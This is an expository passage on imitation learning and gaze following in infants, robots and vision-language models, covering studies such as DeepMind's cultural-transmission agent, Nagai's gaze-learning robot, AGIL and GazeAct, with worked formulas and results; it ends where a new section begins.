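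### Following a guide and remembering the route

Avishkar Bhoopchand and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent that could learn a route from an unfamiliar demonstrator in an unfamiliar world. They described it in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) and published a journal version in 2023.

The agent moves through simulated 3D landscapes with hills, obstacles and several coloured spheres. It earns points by visiting the spheres in the right order and loses points when it enters a wrong one. The order repeats in a cycle but is different in each world, and the agent can't tell it from the landscape. With five spheres there are 24 possible cycles, so the agent can lose many points finding the right one by trial and error. A second player, the expert, knows the order and follows it.

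The agent observes only where the expert goes, whereas a cloned policy is trained on a record of the expert's actions. The agent also learns on two timescales. Over many episodes, reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of its network. Within an episode the weights stay fixed, and whatever the agent learns from the expert is held only in the network's memory. Training thus produces a general ability to learn from a demonstrator, which the agent then uses in a new world without further training.

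The researchers removed parts of the training one at a time to find out which ones the agent needed:

- **Memory.** The network carries information forward from one step to the next. An agent without memory could follow the expert but could not repeat the route later.
- **Expert dropout.** The expert disappears at some point during the episode. If it always stayed, following it would be enough to earn the points, and the agent would have no reason to remember where it went.
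- **Attention loss.** The network has to predict where the other player is, in addition to earning points. This teaches it to keep track of the expert before it has discovered that the expert is useful.
- **Automatic domain randomisation.** The computer varies the worlds and the expert's behaviour, and widens the range as the agent improves. The agent therefore can't rely on one kind of landscape.

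To measure how much the agent learned from the expert, Bhoopchand and colleagues used the score

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

where E is what the expert earns, A_full is what the agent earns with the expert present throughout, A_half with the expert present for the first half, and A_solo with no expert. Suppose the expert earns 20 points. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing earns 20, 10 and 0, so its CT is 0.75. An agent that also remembers the route earns 20, 20 and 0, and its CT is 1. An agent that can find the order equally well by itself earns 20 each time, so its CT is 0. It does the task very well, but it owes nothing to the expert.

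The trained agent followed experts in new worlds and kept to the route after they had left, even when the object positions, game structure and expert behaviour differed from those in training. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) reports that the agent could also learn from a single human demonstration, although it had trained only with programmed experts.

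Like the infants with the lamp, the agent can act on a demonstration after the demonstrator has left, but it only has to remember until the end of the episode, whereas the infants remembered for a week. The navigation task also doesn't test most of what the experiments with children studied. The expert visits spheres in a simple world, so the agent never has to infer whether a constraint, such as having its hands full, explains what the expert did.

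If the expert ran a pointless loop between two spheres, the agent might well follow, because following experts has earned it points before. This would look like over-imitation, but it would come from habit, which Lyons and colleagues rejected as an explanation for children's over-imitation. The agent would also have a reason to drop the loop once it knew the order of the spheres, because a faster circuit earns more points.

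### Same goal, different body

The agent and its expert in the simulation moved in the same way, but a robot that watches a differently built robot faces the correspondence problem. In *Cross-Robot Behavior Adaptation through Intention Alignment* (2026), Chen, Gao and colleagues try to avoid this problem with Intention-Aligned Imitation Learning, which compares goals instead of movements.

Each robot already has a repertoire of behaviours, and people have described examples of these in words. Training turns both the movements and the descriptions into lists of numbers, or points in a space. It places each movement close to its description, so behaviours with the same purpose end up near each other even if the robots that perform them look nothing alike. When a robot watches a demonstration, it finds the point for what it has seen and performs the closest behaviour in its own repertoire.

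Suppose a four-legged robot walks to a blue box and stands facing it. A drone has learned three behaviours: hovering over the blue box, hovering over the red box, and landing. The demonstration might have a similarity of 0.9 to the first behaviour, 0.4 to the second and 0.1 to the third, so the drone hovers over the blue box, copying the goal of watching the box but not the leg movements.

The researchers tested the method with seven different robots in 30 real-world scenarios where the robots worked together on multi-step tasks. They report that the robots adapted reliably to differences in bodies, movements and tasks. The method can also transfer a task from one team of robots to another and divide the work according to what each robot can do.

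In Miller's *Robots learn by imitating other robots*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis, one of the researchers, Chongjie Zhang, compares the method to human cultural learning and cites evidence that people prioritize a demonstrator's goals over exact movements. The infants who saw the blanket and then used their hands fit this description, as do the children who found an easier way to turn the basket. The children with the transparent box don't, because they could see the goal and still copied a step that didn't serve it.

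The robots' copying is closer to emulation, the chimpanzees' approach to the transparent box. The robots choose from what they can already do, whereas the infants learned a new way to switch on a lamp. A robot that keeps only the goal will also drop steps that matter for social reasons. If somebody shows it how to serve tea and bows before handing over the cup, a description such as "give the guest tea" leaves out the bow. The robot will bow only if someone included bowing in the description and the robot has a suitable movement.

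In *Mimic Intent, Not Just Trajectories*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues separate the goal of a demonstrated movement from its details without using words. They break the movement down by frequency, which distinguishes its overall shape from its fine detail, so that a robot can keep the intention but adapt the movement.

*Any2Act* (2026) instead translates each demonstration into the terms of the robot that has to carry it out. The robot's model takes the demonstration as an input, much as a language model takes an example in a prompt, and small additional networks adjust for its source. The researchers tried human videos, simulated demonstrations, recordings made with a handheld gripper, and demonstrations by two other robots. The robot was 74% to 91% as successful with these as with demonstrations recorded on its own body. Demonstrations by the other robots worked least well, because those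 robots both looked and moved differently.

### Copying and inventing

A child who has learned to use a tool by copying may later need to do without it. Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik argued in 2023 that language models are good at passing on what people already know, as writing and libraries are, but much worse at finding something new. They tested this with everyday objects. In one example, somebody has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a stove or a teapot with a round base. The solution is to trace round the teapot, even though people associate compasses with rulers rather than teapots.

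Children aged 3 to 7 chose the useful object about 85% of the time, and adults about 95%. The language models ranged from about 8% to about 75%, with GPT-4 doing best. When asked instead which object went with the compass, the better models came much closer to the human scores. The models had therefore learned which things people usually mention together, but were less reliable at working out what an object could be used for.

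In a later study, *KiVA* (2024), Yiu and colleagues gave children, adults and newer models, including OpenAI's o1, puzzles in which they saw one object change and had to apply the same change to another. The models could often identify what had changed, such as the colour or the size, but had more trouble working out how it had changed and applying the rule to a new object, especially when the change was a rotation or a reflection. Children did better at all three stages. The models in both studies are now several generations old, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

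## Learning to follow another's gaze

To learn from an adult's words or actions, a child often has to work out what the adult is attending to. Infants get much better at following other people's gaze around their first birthday, and this probably helps them learn words. Since the 1990s, researchers have built robots and simulated infants that follow gaze, partly to test theories about how real infants learn to do it. In a controlled test, most vision-language models could not reliably tell which object on a table a person was looking at, even though such models train on vast numbers of images.

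### Looking at the same thing

Kaplan and Hafner (2006) argue in *The challenges of joint attention* that two people can look at the same thing without joint attention. For example, a mother and her child may both turn towards a barking dog, but each would have turned without the other. They may also happen to notice the same ball without noticing each other.

One-sided gaze following doesn't count as joint attention either. If a child follows her mother's gaze up to a bird, the mother may not know that the child is looking too. Even mutual awareness is not enough for Kaplan and Hafner. In one of their examples, two robots look at a toy rabbit and each can tell that the other is looking, but one wants to play with it and the other is only attracted by its colour.

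Joint attention, in the strict sense, is a coordinated activity in which both parties aim to attend to the same aspect of their surroundings. It requires following the other's attention, directing it (for example by pointing), taking turns, and understanding that the other has intentions. Some researchers use the term more loosely for any two agents that look at the same thing. Most of the robots and models below only follow gaze, which is one part of joint attention in the strict sense.

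### What infants can do at different ages

Michael Scaife and Jerome Bruner published the classic experiment on gaze following in 1975. An adult made eye contact with an infant and then silently turned to look to one side. About 30% of infants aged 2 to 4 months looked the same way at least once in two attempts, as did all infants aged 11 to 14 months. Because one correct turn in two attempts was enough to count, some of the youngest infants may have turned that way by chance.

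George Butterworth and colleagues later put objects in the room to see how precisely infants could follow a gaze. Kaplan and Hafner summarise the results. At 6 months, infants looked towards the correct side of the room but could be wrong by as much as 60 degrees. At 9 months, they followed the direction accurately but looked no further than the first object they saw along it. At 12 months, they could find the right object if it was already in view, and at 18 months they also turned round to look for objects behind them.

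These ages depend on the experiment. In 2000, Deák, Flom and Pick found that 12-month-olds sometimes followed an adult's gaze to targets behind them. According to Deák's *When and Where Do Infants Follow Gaze?*, whether an infant follows an adult's gaze depends on where the target is, how striking it is, how easily the infant can see the gaze shift, and whether anything else in the room is distracting.

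An infant who turns when an adult turns may be following the adult's head rather than the eyes. Valerie Corkum and Chris Moore tested this in 1995 by having an adult turn the head one way and the eyes the other. The 12-month-olds generally followed the head. By 18 months, infants turned more often when the head and eyes moved together than when only the head moved, so they had begun to use the eyes as a cue too.

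Brooks and Meltzoff (2005), in *The development of gaze following and its relation to language*, used a simpler test with 96 infants aged 9 to 11 months. An adult turned towards a target with her eyes either open or closed. The 9-month-olds followed her equally often either way, but the 10- and 11-month-olds followed more often when her eyes were open. By 10 months, infants thus seem to know that it matters whether the adult's eyes are open, although they may still rely on her head to tell which way to look.

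### Finding out what a word refers to

When a parent beside a pond says "look, a heron", a child who doesn't know the word could think it means the bird, the water or the reeds. Seeing where the parent is looking leaves far fewer possibilities.

In the early 1990s, Dare Baldwin tested whether infants use a speaker's gaze to work out what a new word refers to. An infant played with one new toy while another was hidden in a bucket. The experimenter waited until the infant was looking at the first toy, then looked into the bucket and said a made-up name. When Baldwin later asked for the toy by that name, infants aged about a year and a half tended to choose the one from the bucket. If they had simply connected the name with whatever they were looking at, they would have chosen their own toy.

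Children learn words more easily when the adult follows their gaze. In 1986, Michael Tomasello and Michael Jeffrey Farrar recorded 24 children playing with their mothers at 15 and 21 months. Children whose mothers talked about what the child was already attending to had larger vocabularies at 21 months, while those whose mothers more often tried to redirect their attention had smaller ones. This correlation could have other causes. For example, a mother may redirect a child more often because the child is struggling to follow the conversation. Tomasello and Farrar therefore taught new words to ten 17-month-olds, who learned the words better when the adult named something they were already looking at. This is stronger evidence of a causal effect, though the group was very small.

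Brooks and Meltzoff also found that infants who followed gaze more at 10 and 11 months had higher language scores at 18 months. That fits Baldwin's results, but infants who develop quickly in general might be ahead in both gaze following and language.

### A robot built in stages

In the 1990s, Brian Scassellati of MIT planned a series of social skills for Cog, a humanoid robot with a head, a torso and arms. Scassellati, in *Imitation and Mechanisms of Joint Attention*, based the plan on research with children. The robot would acquire four abilities, each building on the ones before:

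1. It makes eye contact by finding a face and the eyes in it.
2. It follows the person's gaze to an object.
3. It points at an object it wants, as infants do when they reach for something too far away.
4. It points at an object to get the person to look at it too.

Engineers programmed much of this, but Cog learned some of the movements by practising. To learn to point, it looked at a target, stretched out its arm and used its cameras to find its moving hand. If the hand appeared to the left of the target, the computer shifted the arm movement for that target to the right. Because Cog produced its own training examples this way, nobody had to label the correct arm positions.

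By breaking the problem into stages, the engineers could test each skill separately and use it in the next stage. However, DePalma and Breazeal (2016), in *Towards learning through robotic interaction alone*, note that the system could follow a gaze or a pointing gesture to a place but could not recognise the object there. Such a robot could find the heron but would not recognise another heron later. Scassellati's design also couldn't explain how infants come to follow gaze, because the designers had supplied that ability.

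### Learning without being told the answer

In *How does an infant acquire the ability of joint attention?*, Nagai, Hosoda and Asada tried to answer that question with a robot that learned to follow gaze. A caregiver sat facing the robot and looked at one of several objects, but never told the robot whether it had found the right one.

The robot started out with a tendency to look at bright colours. It also had a small neural network, whose inputs were a 30-by-25-pixel image of the caregiver's face and the current pan and tilt of the robot's cameras. The network's output was a camera movement. Each round of learning worked as follows:

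1. The robot looks at the caregiver's face.
2. It turns its cameras, either towards a bright object in view or in the direction the network suggests.
3. If an object ends up near the centre of the camera image, the network trains to predict that camera movement from the face and the starting angles.
4. As training goes on, the robot follows the network more often and the bright colours less often.

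In step 3, the robot checks only that it has found an object, so many of its training examples are wrong. With five objects, only about one in five is right at first. The method works because the wrong examples have no consistent relation to the caregiver's face.

When the caregiver looks at an object 15 degrees to the left, the robot might happen to look there too one time in five. The other four times, it looks at objects scattered evenly to both sides, so those angles average zero. A network that minimises the squared error would learn to turn about 3 degrees to the left, which is the correct direction but much too small a turn. Once the network has more control over the cameras, the robot looks left more often when the caregiver does, so more of its new examples are correct and its estimate improves.

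The researchers recorded 125 examples on the real robot, then trained it in simulation, placing the other objects at random. They tried this with 1, 3, 5 and 10 objects. In each case, the robot's success rate started at chance, which is 10% with ten objects, and was high after about 300,000 steps.

The robot also seemed to go through Butterworth's stages. Early in training, it mostly looked at whatever was bright and in view. Later it followed the caregiver's gaze to objects it could already see, and finally to objects outside its initial view, shifting its gaze several times to find them. Nagai and colleagues compared these stages to the behaviour of infants at 6, 12 and 18 months. But they had fixed in advance how quickly the network would take over from the attraction to bright colours, so their design partly determined the timing. They suggested that in future the robot's performance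 should determine when the network takes over.

The robot probably relied mostly on the direction of the caregiver's head, since an eye takes up only a few pixels in such a small image. The caregiver always looked at one of the objects, while real parents also look at the clock or out of the window.

### Following gaze because it pays

*Gaze following* (Triesch, Teuscher and colleagues, 2006) proposed a model in which infants follow gaze because it leads them to interesting sights. Parents tend to look at interesting things, such as a pet that has just come in. An infant who happens to look in the same direction sees the pet too, and becomes more likely to look that way the next time the parent's head is in that position.

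The simulated infant learns by reinforcement learning. It receives a reward for looking at something interesting, and it gradually loses interest in anything it has looked at for a while. One part of the model learns when to look away from the current sight and another learns where to look next. A simplified learning rule for the second part is

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

where the value is how rewarding the infant expects a place to be, given the direction of the parent's head, and α sets how much it learns from each look. Suppose α is 0.1, all the values start at zero and an interesting sight is worth 1 point. The first time the parent looks left and the infant finds something there, the value of looking left goes up to 0.1. The second time, it goes up to 0.19. If there are ten places to look and the parent looks at the interesting one 70% of the time, the value of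 following the parent's gaze will approach 0.7, while a random look is worth only 0.1.

In the simulations, gaze following emerged from a "Basic Set" of conditions, none of which is a mechanism specifically for following gaze. The infant must have certain perceptual skills and preferences, get used to familiar sights, and learn from rewards, and the caregiver must tend to look at interesting things.

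The infant also has to find faces moderately interesting. It gets no information about where to look if it avoids the parent's face, and it never finds out what the parent is looking at if it can't stop looking at the face. Triesch and colleagues changed the model's settings to imitate traits that psychologists associate with autism and Williams syndrome, and gaze following developed late or poorly in both cases. Two very different causes can therefore produce the same problem, so we can't identify the cause from the problem alone.

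Other psychologists argue that infants follow gaze because they understand that the adult sees something. The experiment with closed eyes seems to support them, but an infant could also learn by reward that the direction of an adult's head is a poor guide to interesting sights when the adult's eyes are closed. The simulations show that simple learning could be enough to produce gaze following, but not that infants learn this way.

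Infants' behavior during play also poses a difficulty for any theory in which they need to watch faces. In 2013, Chen Yu and Linda Smith had one-year-olds and their parents wear eye trackers while they played with toys. The infants rarely looked at their parents' faces, but they often looked at the same toy as the parent because they watched the parent's hands. Hands may be the more useful cue at a table full of toys, but they are of little help in finding distant objects.

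### Vision-language models and the direction of the head

Most vision-language models aren't designed to follow gaze, but their training data include many photos of people looking at things. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, tested whether the models had learned to use gaze. They photographed a person sitting at a table with two to four objects and looking at one of them, then asked the models to choose that object from a list.

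In a first round with 900 photos, 94 of 111 models did not do significantly better than guessing. The 59 people who took the test got 89% right. The researchers then took 1,360 new photos for a more detailed study of a few models. These are the results when the person in the photo could hold his head however he liked:

| | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
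| GazeLLE | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

The people's scores are from the first set of photos, which Zhang and colleagues consider about equally hard. GazeLLE, a specialised gaze model, had matched human performance on a standard set of internet photos, but in many of those, head direction is enough to find the answer.

To find out what the models relied on, the researchers also took photos in which the man kept his head facing one object while moving his eyes from one object to the next. Only his eyes differed between these photos, so a model that uses the eyes should change its answer. All the models in the detailed study gave the same answer across such photos more often than chance would predict. They also did better when his head and eyes pointed the same way, and their errors were larger when he looked further away from where his head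 was facing.

GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B chose the object the man's head was facing more often than the one he was looking at. In a further test, his eyes had no significant effect on their answers. GPT-4o, an older model, responded somewhat to the eyes but relied mostly on the head. The 12-month-olds in Corkum and Moore's experiment made a similar mistake.

Poor image quality doesn't explain the results, because people saw the photos at the same resolution as the models, and higher resolutions didn't help GPT-5.2. The models could also identify the objects. Telling them the objects' names from left to right raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o by only about 2 percentage points and did not significantly help the others. A bias towards the head's direction can't be the only problem, since the models also did worse than people when the man's head and eyes pointed at the same object.

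Zhang and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause, because photos with clearly visible eyes are rare, and photos in which the eyes point in a different direction from the head are presumably rarer still. As a first test, they fine-tuned GazeLLE on 70% of their own photos and tested it on others. Its accuracy rose from 65% to 77% on photos with a natural head position. When the head and eyes pointed in different directions, accuracy rose from 16% to 34%, which is still low. Some of the improvement may not carry over to other people, because the test photos showed the same three people as the training photos.

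Fine-tuning also helps vision-language models, which are a different kind of model from GazeLLE. In *VL4Gaze*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked models which of eight directions a person was looking in. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 58% of the time and GPT-5 44%. A much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, reached 85% after training on several hundred thousand questions about gaze.

### Finding the target and judging the relationship

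Recognising that two people are looking at each other is a different task from finding the exact point someone is looking at. *Eyes on VLM* (Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using existing collections of photos and videos. For the first task in the table below, the models had to mark the point a person was looking at. The error is the angle, measured from the person's head, between the marked point and the correct one. The other two tasks were yes-or-no questions about pairs of people, scored with F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms.

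| Model | Error in gaze direction | Looking at each other (F1) | Sharing attention (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised gaze model | 11.0° | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 16.4° | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT-5.4 Thinking | 22.4° | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.9° | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 14.2° | 0.93 | 0.72 |

ChatGPT's estimates of gaze direction had twice the error of the specialised model's, but ChatGPT was almost as good at recognising when two people were looking at each other. The researchers suggest that general models make up for this inaccuracy by using social context. For example, two people shaking hands are probably looking at each other.

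However, the F1 scores make the general models look closer to the specialised one than they are. Half of the test pairs were real cases, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 0.67. On shared attention, the best general models scored only slightly higher than that, and the original Qwen3-VL-8B scored lower. The general models are therefore fairly good at recognising eye contact, but not at recognising when two people are attending to the same thing.

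Gemini did much better here than GPT-5.2's results with the objects on the table would suggest. One reason may be that everyday photos offer many clues besides the eyes, such as what a person is holding. Another may be that Zhang and colleagues asked for an answer without explanation, whereas Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues had the models reason step by step when locating a target. In a separate comparison, step-by-step prompts with two worked examples reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's average error from 48.5 to 30.7 degrees. Neither study covers models released since, which may be better at using clues from the eyes.

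### Learning words from one child's camera

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues reported in *Science* that a neural network had learned words without any mechanism for following gaze. They trained it on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head at various times between the ages of 6 and 25 months, pairing still images from the video with a transcript of what people were saying at the time.

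The network learned to tell which words went with which image. It turns both into lists of numbers and calculates a similarity s between them. For each image, training reduces the penalty

−log [exp(s(image, its words)) / Σ exp(s(image, words′))]

where the sum runs over the correct words and the words from other moments in the same batch. The expression in brackets has the same form as the formula for noisily rational choice, with similarity in place of reward. If the correct words have a similarity of 2 and three other sets of words have a similarity of 0, the network gives the correct words a probability of 71% and the penalty is 0.34. The network also trains in the other direction, finding the right image for each set of words.

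Many of the pairs are misleading, because people often talk about things that are not in view. Like the wrong examples in the training of Nagai's robot, the misleading pairs mostly have no consistent pattern. The network can learn to connect "ball" with balls if the word comes up more often when a ball is in the picture than when one isn't.

Vong and colleagues tested the network on 22 words from the recordings. Given a word and four images from the child's camera, it chose the right image about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When tested on more words, with photos of unfamiliar examples on a plain background, it was right only about 35% of the time.

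The network therefore learned what some words refer to from recordings of about 1% of one child's waking hours, without following anyone's gaze or having any built-in knowledge of language. This is evidence against the view that a learner needs social understanding to start learning word meanings.

But the study doesn't show that children learn without joint attention. The child chose where to point the camera, perhaps often by following his parents' gaze or hands. His parents probably often talked about what he was looking at, as the mothers in Tomasello and Farrar's study did. The network could benefit from this joint attention without being capable of it. It also received a written transcript, whereas a child has to pick out words from continuous speech. The researchers tested mainly names for visible things.

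If the infants in Baldwin's bucket experiment had worn cameras, the recordings would have shown the toy in front of them when the experimenter said the new word. A network that learned only from those recordings would have connected the word with the wrong toy, while the infants used the experimenter's gaze to find the right one.

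## Training a policy on where the demonstrator looks

An eye tracker can record where a demonstrator looks, so a learning agent doesn't have to infer it from a picture of a face, which most vision-language models do badly. Researchers first trained policies on recorded gaze from Atari players, and later from people operating robot arms. In both cases, policies usually did better when their training included gaze.

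### Atari players with an eye tracker

In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and shoots at enemies. Suppose one enemy is to the left of the submarine and an identical one is above it. The player might move left to go after the first or up to go after the second, so a cloned policy can't predict the move from the picture alone. It can predict the move if it is also told which enemy the player was looking at.

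In *AGIL*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) recorded three amateur players for about 22 hours in eight Atari games. The game advanced only while the player pressed a key. People take about a quarter of a second to react, so in a continuous game the computer would have paired each action with an image that appeared well after the one the player was reacting to.

AGIL, short for Attention Guided Imitation Learning, works as follows:

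1. A gaze network receives the last four game images and learns to produce a heatmap of where the player is probably looking.
2. The computer multiplies the current image by the heatmap, so the places the player probably looks at stay visible and the rest goes dark.
3. A policy network with two branches receives the original image in one and the darkened image in the other, and averages their outputs to predict the player's action.

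The policy needs the original image because a player may remember an enemy without looking at it. When the policy plays on its own, there is no human gaze to track, so it uses the gaze network's predictions.

With gaze, the policy predicted 62% of the players' actions correctly in Seaquest, up from 46%, and 71% in Ms. Pac-Man, up from 55%. In Freeway, where it was already right 97% of the time, gaze made almost no difference. Fifteen minutes of one person's play was enough to train the gaze network to make fairly accurate predictions. When the researchers tested it on a different player, it was less accurate, and the correlation between predicted and actual gaze fell from 0.48 to 0.39.

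*Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) extended the recordings to 20 games and 117 hours of play by four people. Adding gaze raised the policy's score in 19 of the 20 games, by an average of 115%. Without Breakout, where the score rose by 1,138%, the average would be about 60%.

In Breakout, the policy's predictions of the player's actions improved by only 1%. In Space Invaders, they improved by 9%, but the score rose by less than half a percent. The score depends on which mistakes a policy makes as well as how many, and in Breakout the player loses a life after missing a single ball.

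### Using gaze only during training

AGIL's second branch makes the policy network larger, which might help even without gaze. Saran, Short and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* by feeding the original image into both branches. The larger network still did better than plain cloning, so part of AGIL's improvement did not come from gaze.

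Their own method leaves the policy network as it is and adds a penalty during training. One layer of the network produces a map of how strongly it responds to each part of the image. The computer converts this map into shares f that add up to 1, does the same with the gaze heatmap to get shares g, and calculates

gaze penalty = Σ gᵢ log(gᵢ / fᵢ)

This penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two sets of shares are identical. If the player looks only at the ball and half of the network's response is there, the penalty is log 2, or about 0.69. If 90% of the response is there, the penalty is about 0.11.

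A place the player didn't look at adds nothing to the sum, because its g is zero. Saran and colleagues wanted this because such places can still matter to the player's decision. The network can therefore respond to them too, although it can't ignore the ball, since the shares have to add up to 1. The total loss is

(1 − α) × cloning loss + α × gaze penalty

where α sets how much the gaze counts. The policy no longer needs any gaze, recorded or predicted, once training is over.

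With 15 minutes of demonstrations per game, this method beat plain cloning in 19 of 20 games. Its average improvement was 95%, compared with 10% for AGIL. But Saran and colleagues had to try several values of α, and they describe the need for extensive tuning as a limitation.

To test whether gaze reduces causal confusion, they also wrote the player's previous action onto each game image. Plain cloning lost 48% of its score on average and the version with gaze lost 34%. The gaze penalty thus made the policy less likely to copy the misleading text, although it didn't solve the problem.

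A robot's surroundings keep changing while a person decides what to do, so *Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction* (2021) presents a network for real-time tasks. The network learns to predict the person's gaze and actions together. It completed significantly more tasks and took more efficient paths than a version without gaze.

### Recording gaze on the robot's own camera image

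*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied a gaze penalty to vision-language-action models. Twenty people each gave 15 demonstrations of each of 40 tasks, such as opening a rice cooker or putting a pill in a pill case. The 12,000 demonstrations lasted about 30 seconds each, or roughly 100 hours in total.

The operators controlled ALOHA robot arms while watching a screen that showed the image from one of the robot's three cameras. They could switch between a camera above the table and one on each wrist. An eye tracker recorded their gaze on the screen 300 times a second, so each gaze point was already a position in an image the robot's policy would receive.

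The policy receives all three images at once, so the computer also has to find the same place in the two images the operator wasn't watching. It uses the distance to the object and the positions of the cameras to calculate where the place should appear, then corrects this estimate by matching visual details. In a check on 300 pairs of images, the result was off by an average of 1.36 patches (the small squares the model divides each image into). For 29% of the right wrist camera's targets and 21% of the left's, the computer couldn't find a reliable match and used the centre of the image instead.

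The computer then turns the gaze into a share for each patch. It draws a blurred spot at each gaze point, combines the spots from a short period, and divides the brightness in each patch by the total brightness of all the patches. Suppose an image has only three patches, showing a cup, a plate and the bare table. If their brightness adds up to 14, 4 and 2, the gaze shares are G = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

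The model has its own attention weights, which determine how strongly each patch influences the way it processes the instruction. These also add up to 1. Suppose that for "put the cup on the plate" they are S = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), so half of the attention is on the bare table. The loss is

L = L_action + λ × KL(G, S)

where L_action is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong movements. Here,

KL(G, S) = 0.7 log(0.7/0.2) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.63

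If training shifts the model's attention to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the divergence falls to about 0.03.

Lambda (λ) sets how heavily the gaze mismatch counts in the loss. At λ = 0.001, the original mismatch adds only 0.0006, so even slightly worse movements can outweigh the benefit of matching the gaze. At λ = 10, it adds 6.3, so if L_action is around 0.1, the model can reduce its loss far more by copying the operator's gaze than by learning to move correctly.

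### What the gaze added

Pani and colleagues trained π0.5 with and without the gaze penalty and tested each version 100 times on each of 18 real tasks. With the penalty, average success rose from 48.1% to 58.6%. In half of the trials, the researchers moved objects, changed their appearance or added distractions. Success in these trials rose from 40.3% to 50.3%, about as much as in the ordinary ones.

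The version with gaze did better on every task, but by very different amounts. It put a cup on a plate in 64 of 100 trials, compared with 39 without gaze. It hammered a nail in 65 trials instead of 62, a difference that could easily be chance. The average improvement is calculated from 1,800 trials per method, so chance in individual trials can't explain it. The trials don't measure how much the result would vary if the researchers trained both versions again.

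On six of the tasks, they also varied the strength of the penalty and replaced the operators' gaze with other targets:

| Target for the model's attention | Average success |
|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | 59.5% |
| Recorded gaze, weak penalty (λ = 0.001) | 73.5% |
| Recorded gaze, medium penalty (λ = 0.01) | 58.0% |
| Recorded gaze, strong penalty (λ = 10) | 38.0% |
| Gaze predicted by another network | 67.2% |
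| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| All patches equally | 49.5% |

The targets in the last two rows both made the robot worse than no target at all. This rules out the explanation that the extra penalty helped regardless of what it referred to, as penalties sometimes do, for example by keeping a network from fitting its training data too closely. In the three-patch example, an equal target of one third per patch would penalise the model for concentrating on the cup. The results also rule out the explanation that the model only needed a push towards the middle of the image, where the objects often are.

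Predicted gaze provided over half of the improvement, but the results don't show that the target has to be gaze. A person or program that marked the cup and the plate might have done as well as the eye tracker, but the experiment didn't test this.

When the computer couldn't transfer the operator's gaze to a wrist camera, it used the centre of the image as the target, even though that target was harmful. Leaving out the penalty for those images might therefore work better. The method is also sensitive to λ, since raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 removed the whole benefit.

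The same penalty helped OpenVLA, a different vision-language-action model, whose average success on six tasks rose from 45.2% to 55.7%.

### Predicting gaze instead of recording it

Most robot recordings contain no gaze data, and nobody can add the operators' real gaze afterwards. Seven months earlier, two of the researchers had used predicted gaze instead. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Pani and Yang (2026) took a network that had learned from first-person videos to predict where people look, applied it to existing robot recordings, and trained a policy with the same kind of penalty.

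On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, average success rose from 82.0% to 90.8%. On a real robot, success on three tasks rose from 32% to 44%, 64% to 72% and 30% to 40%. Weak supervision again worked best, with 82.2% success at λ = 0.01 and 41.6% at λ = 10. This makes it less likely that λ = 0.001 did well in GazeAct by luck.

Pani and Yang checked the predictions by tracking people's eyes as they watched videos of the simulated tasks. The overlap between the 32 patches people looked at most and the 32 the network predicted was 68.6%. But watching a video is different from operating a robot, because an operator has to look for the next place to grasp before the arm gets there.

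Both studies used a part of LIBERO that tests whether the robot can find objects in different positions. In *GazeAct*, recorded gaze raised the success rate from 57.9% to 69.6%. In the earlier study, predicted gaze raised it from 85.9% to 95.5%. The two studies used different base models, so these results don't show that recorded gaze is worse than predicted gaze. But the *GazeAct* policy with gaze did worse than the earlier policy without it, so the choice of model and set-up can matter more than the gaze.

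### Looking at the object you mean

While working, a robot can also use its user's gaze to infer what they want. With four similar cups on a table, looking at the right one is quicker than saying "the red patterned cup with the white lid", which is also easy to misunderstand. In *Gaze2Act*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system for this and tested it on a humanoid robot.

The user wears glasses with a camera and gaze tracking:

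1. The user looks at an object and says a keyword.
2. The computer finds the outline of that object in the image from the glasses.
3. It compares the object's visual features with those of every object in the robot's camera image and picks the best match.
4. It draws an outline around the matching object in the robot's image. If the task depends on which part the robot grasps, such as the handle of a hammer, it also marks the spot the user looked at.
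5. The policy receives this image with an instruction such as "hand over the outlined object", along with a separate code for the object's position and appearance.

The computer then tracks the object, so the user can look elsewhere until the next keyword. Training doesn't need an eye tracker, because people can mark the right objects in the recordings afterwards.

In 15 tasks with 50 trials each, the robot succeeded in 83.5% of trials when it used gaze. A policy that relied on words alone succeeded in 23.2%, and two methods that used words to find and mark the object succeeded in 39.6% and 41.5%. Much of the difference came from choosing the right object, which the robot did in 93% of trials with gaze and in at most 68% with the other methods, even though those methods had received the most specific description possible.

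The task was harder when the user switched to a different object after the robot had started moving. The gaze-based method succeeded in 14 of 30 trials, compared with 4 and 5 for the two methods that used words to mark objects.

The test compared gaze only with methods that relied on language, so it doesn't show that gaze is better than touching the object on a screen. Gaze is useful when the user's hands are busy or can't move, but people also look at things they don't want. The keyword reduces this problem, although Zuo and colleagues note that the user's gaze may still have drifted to something irrelevant.

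### Models that already know where people look

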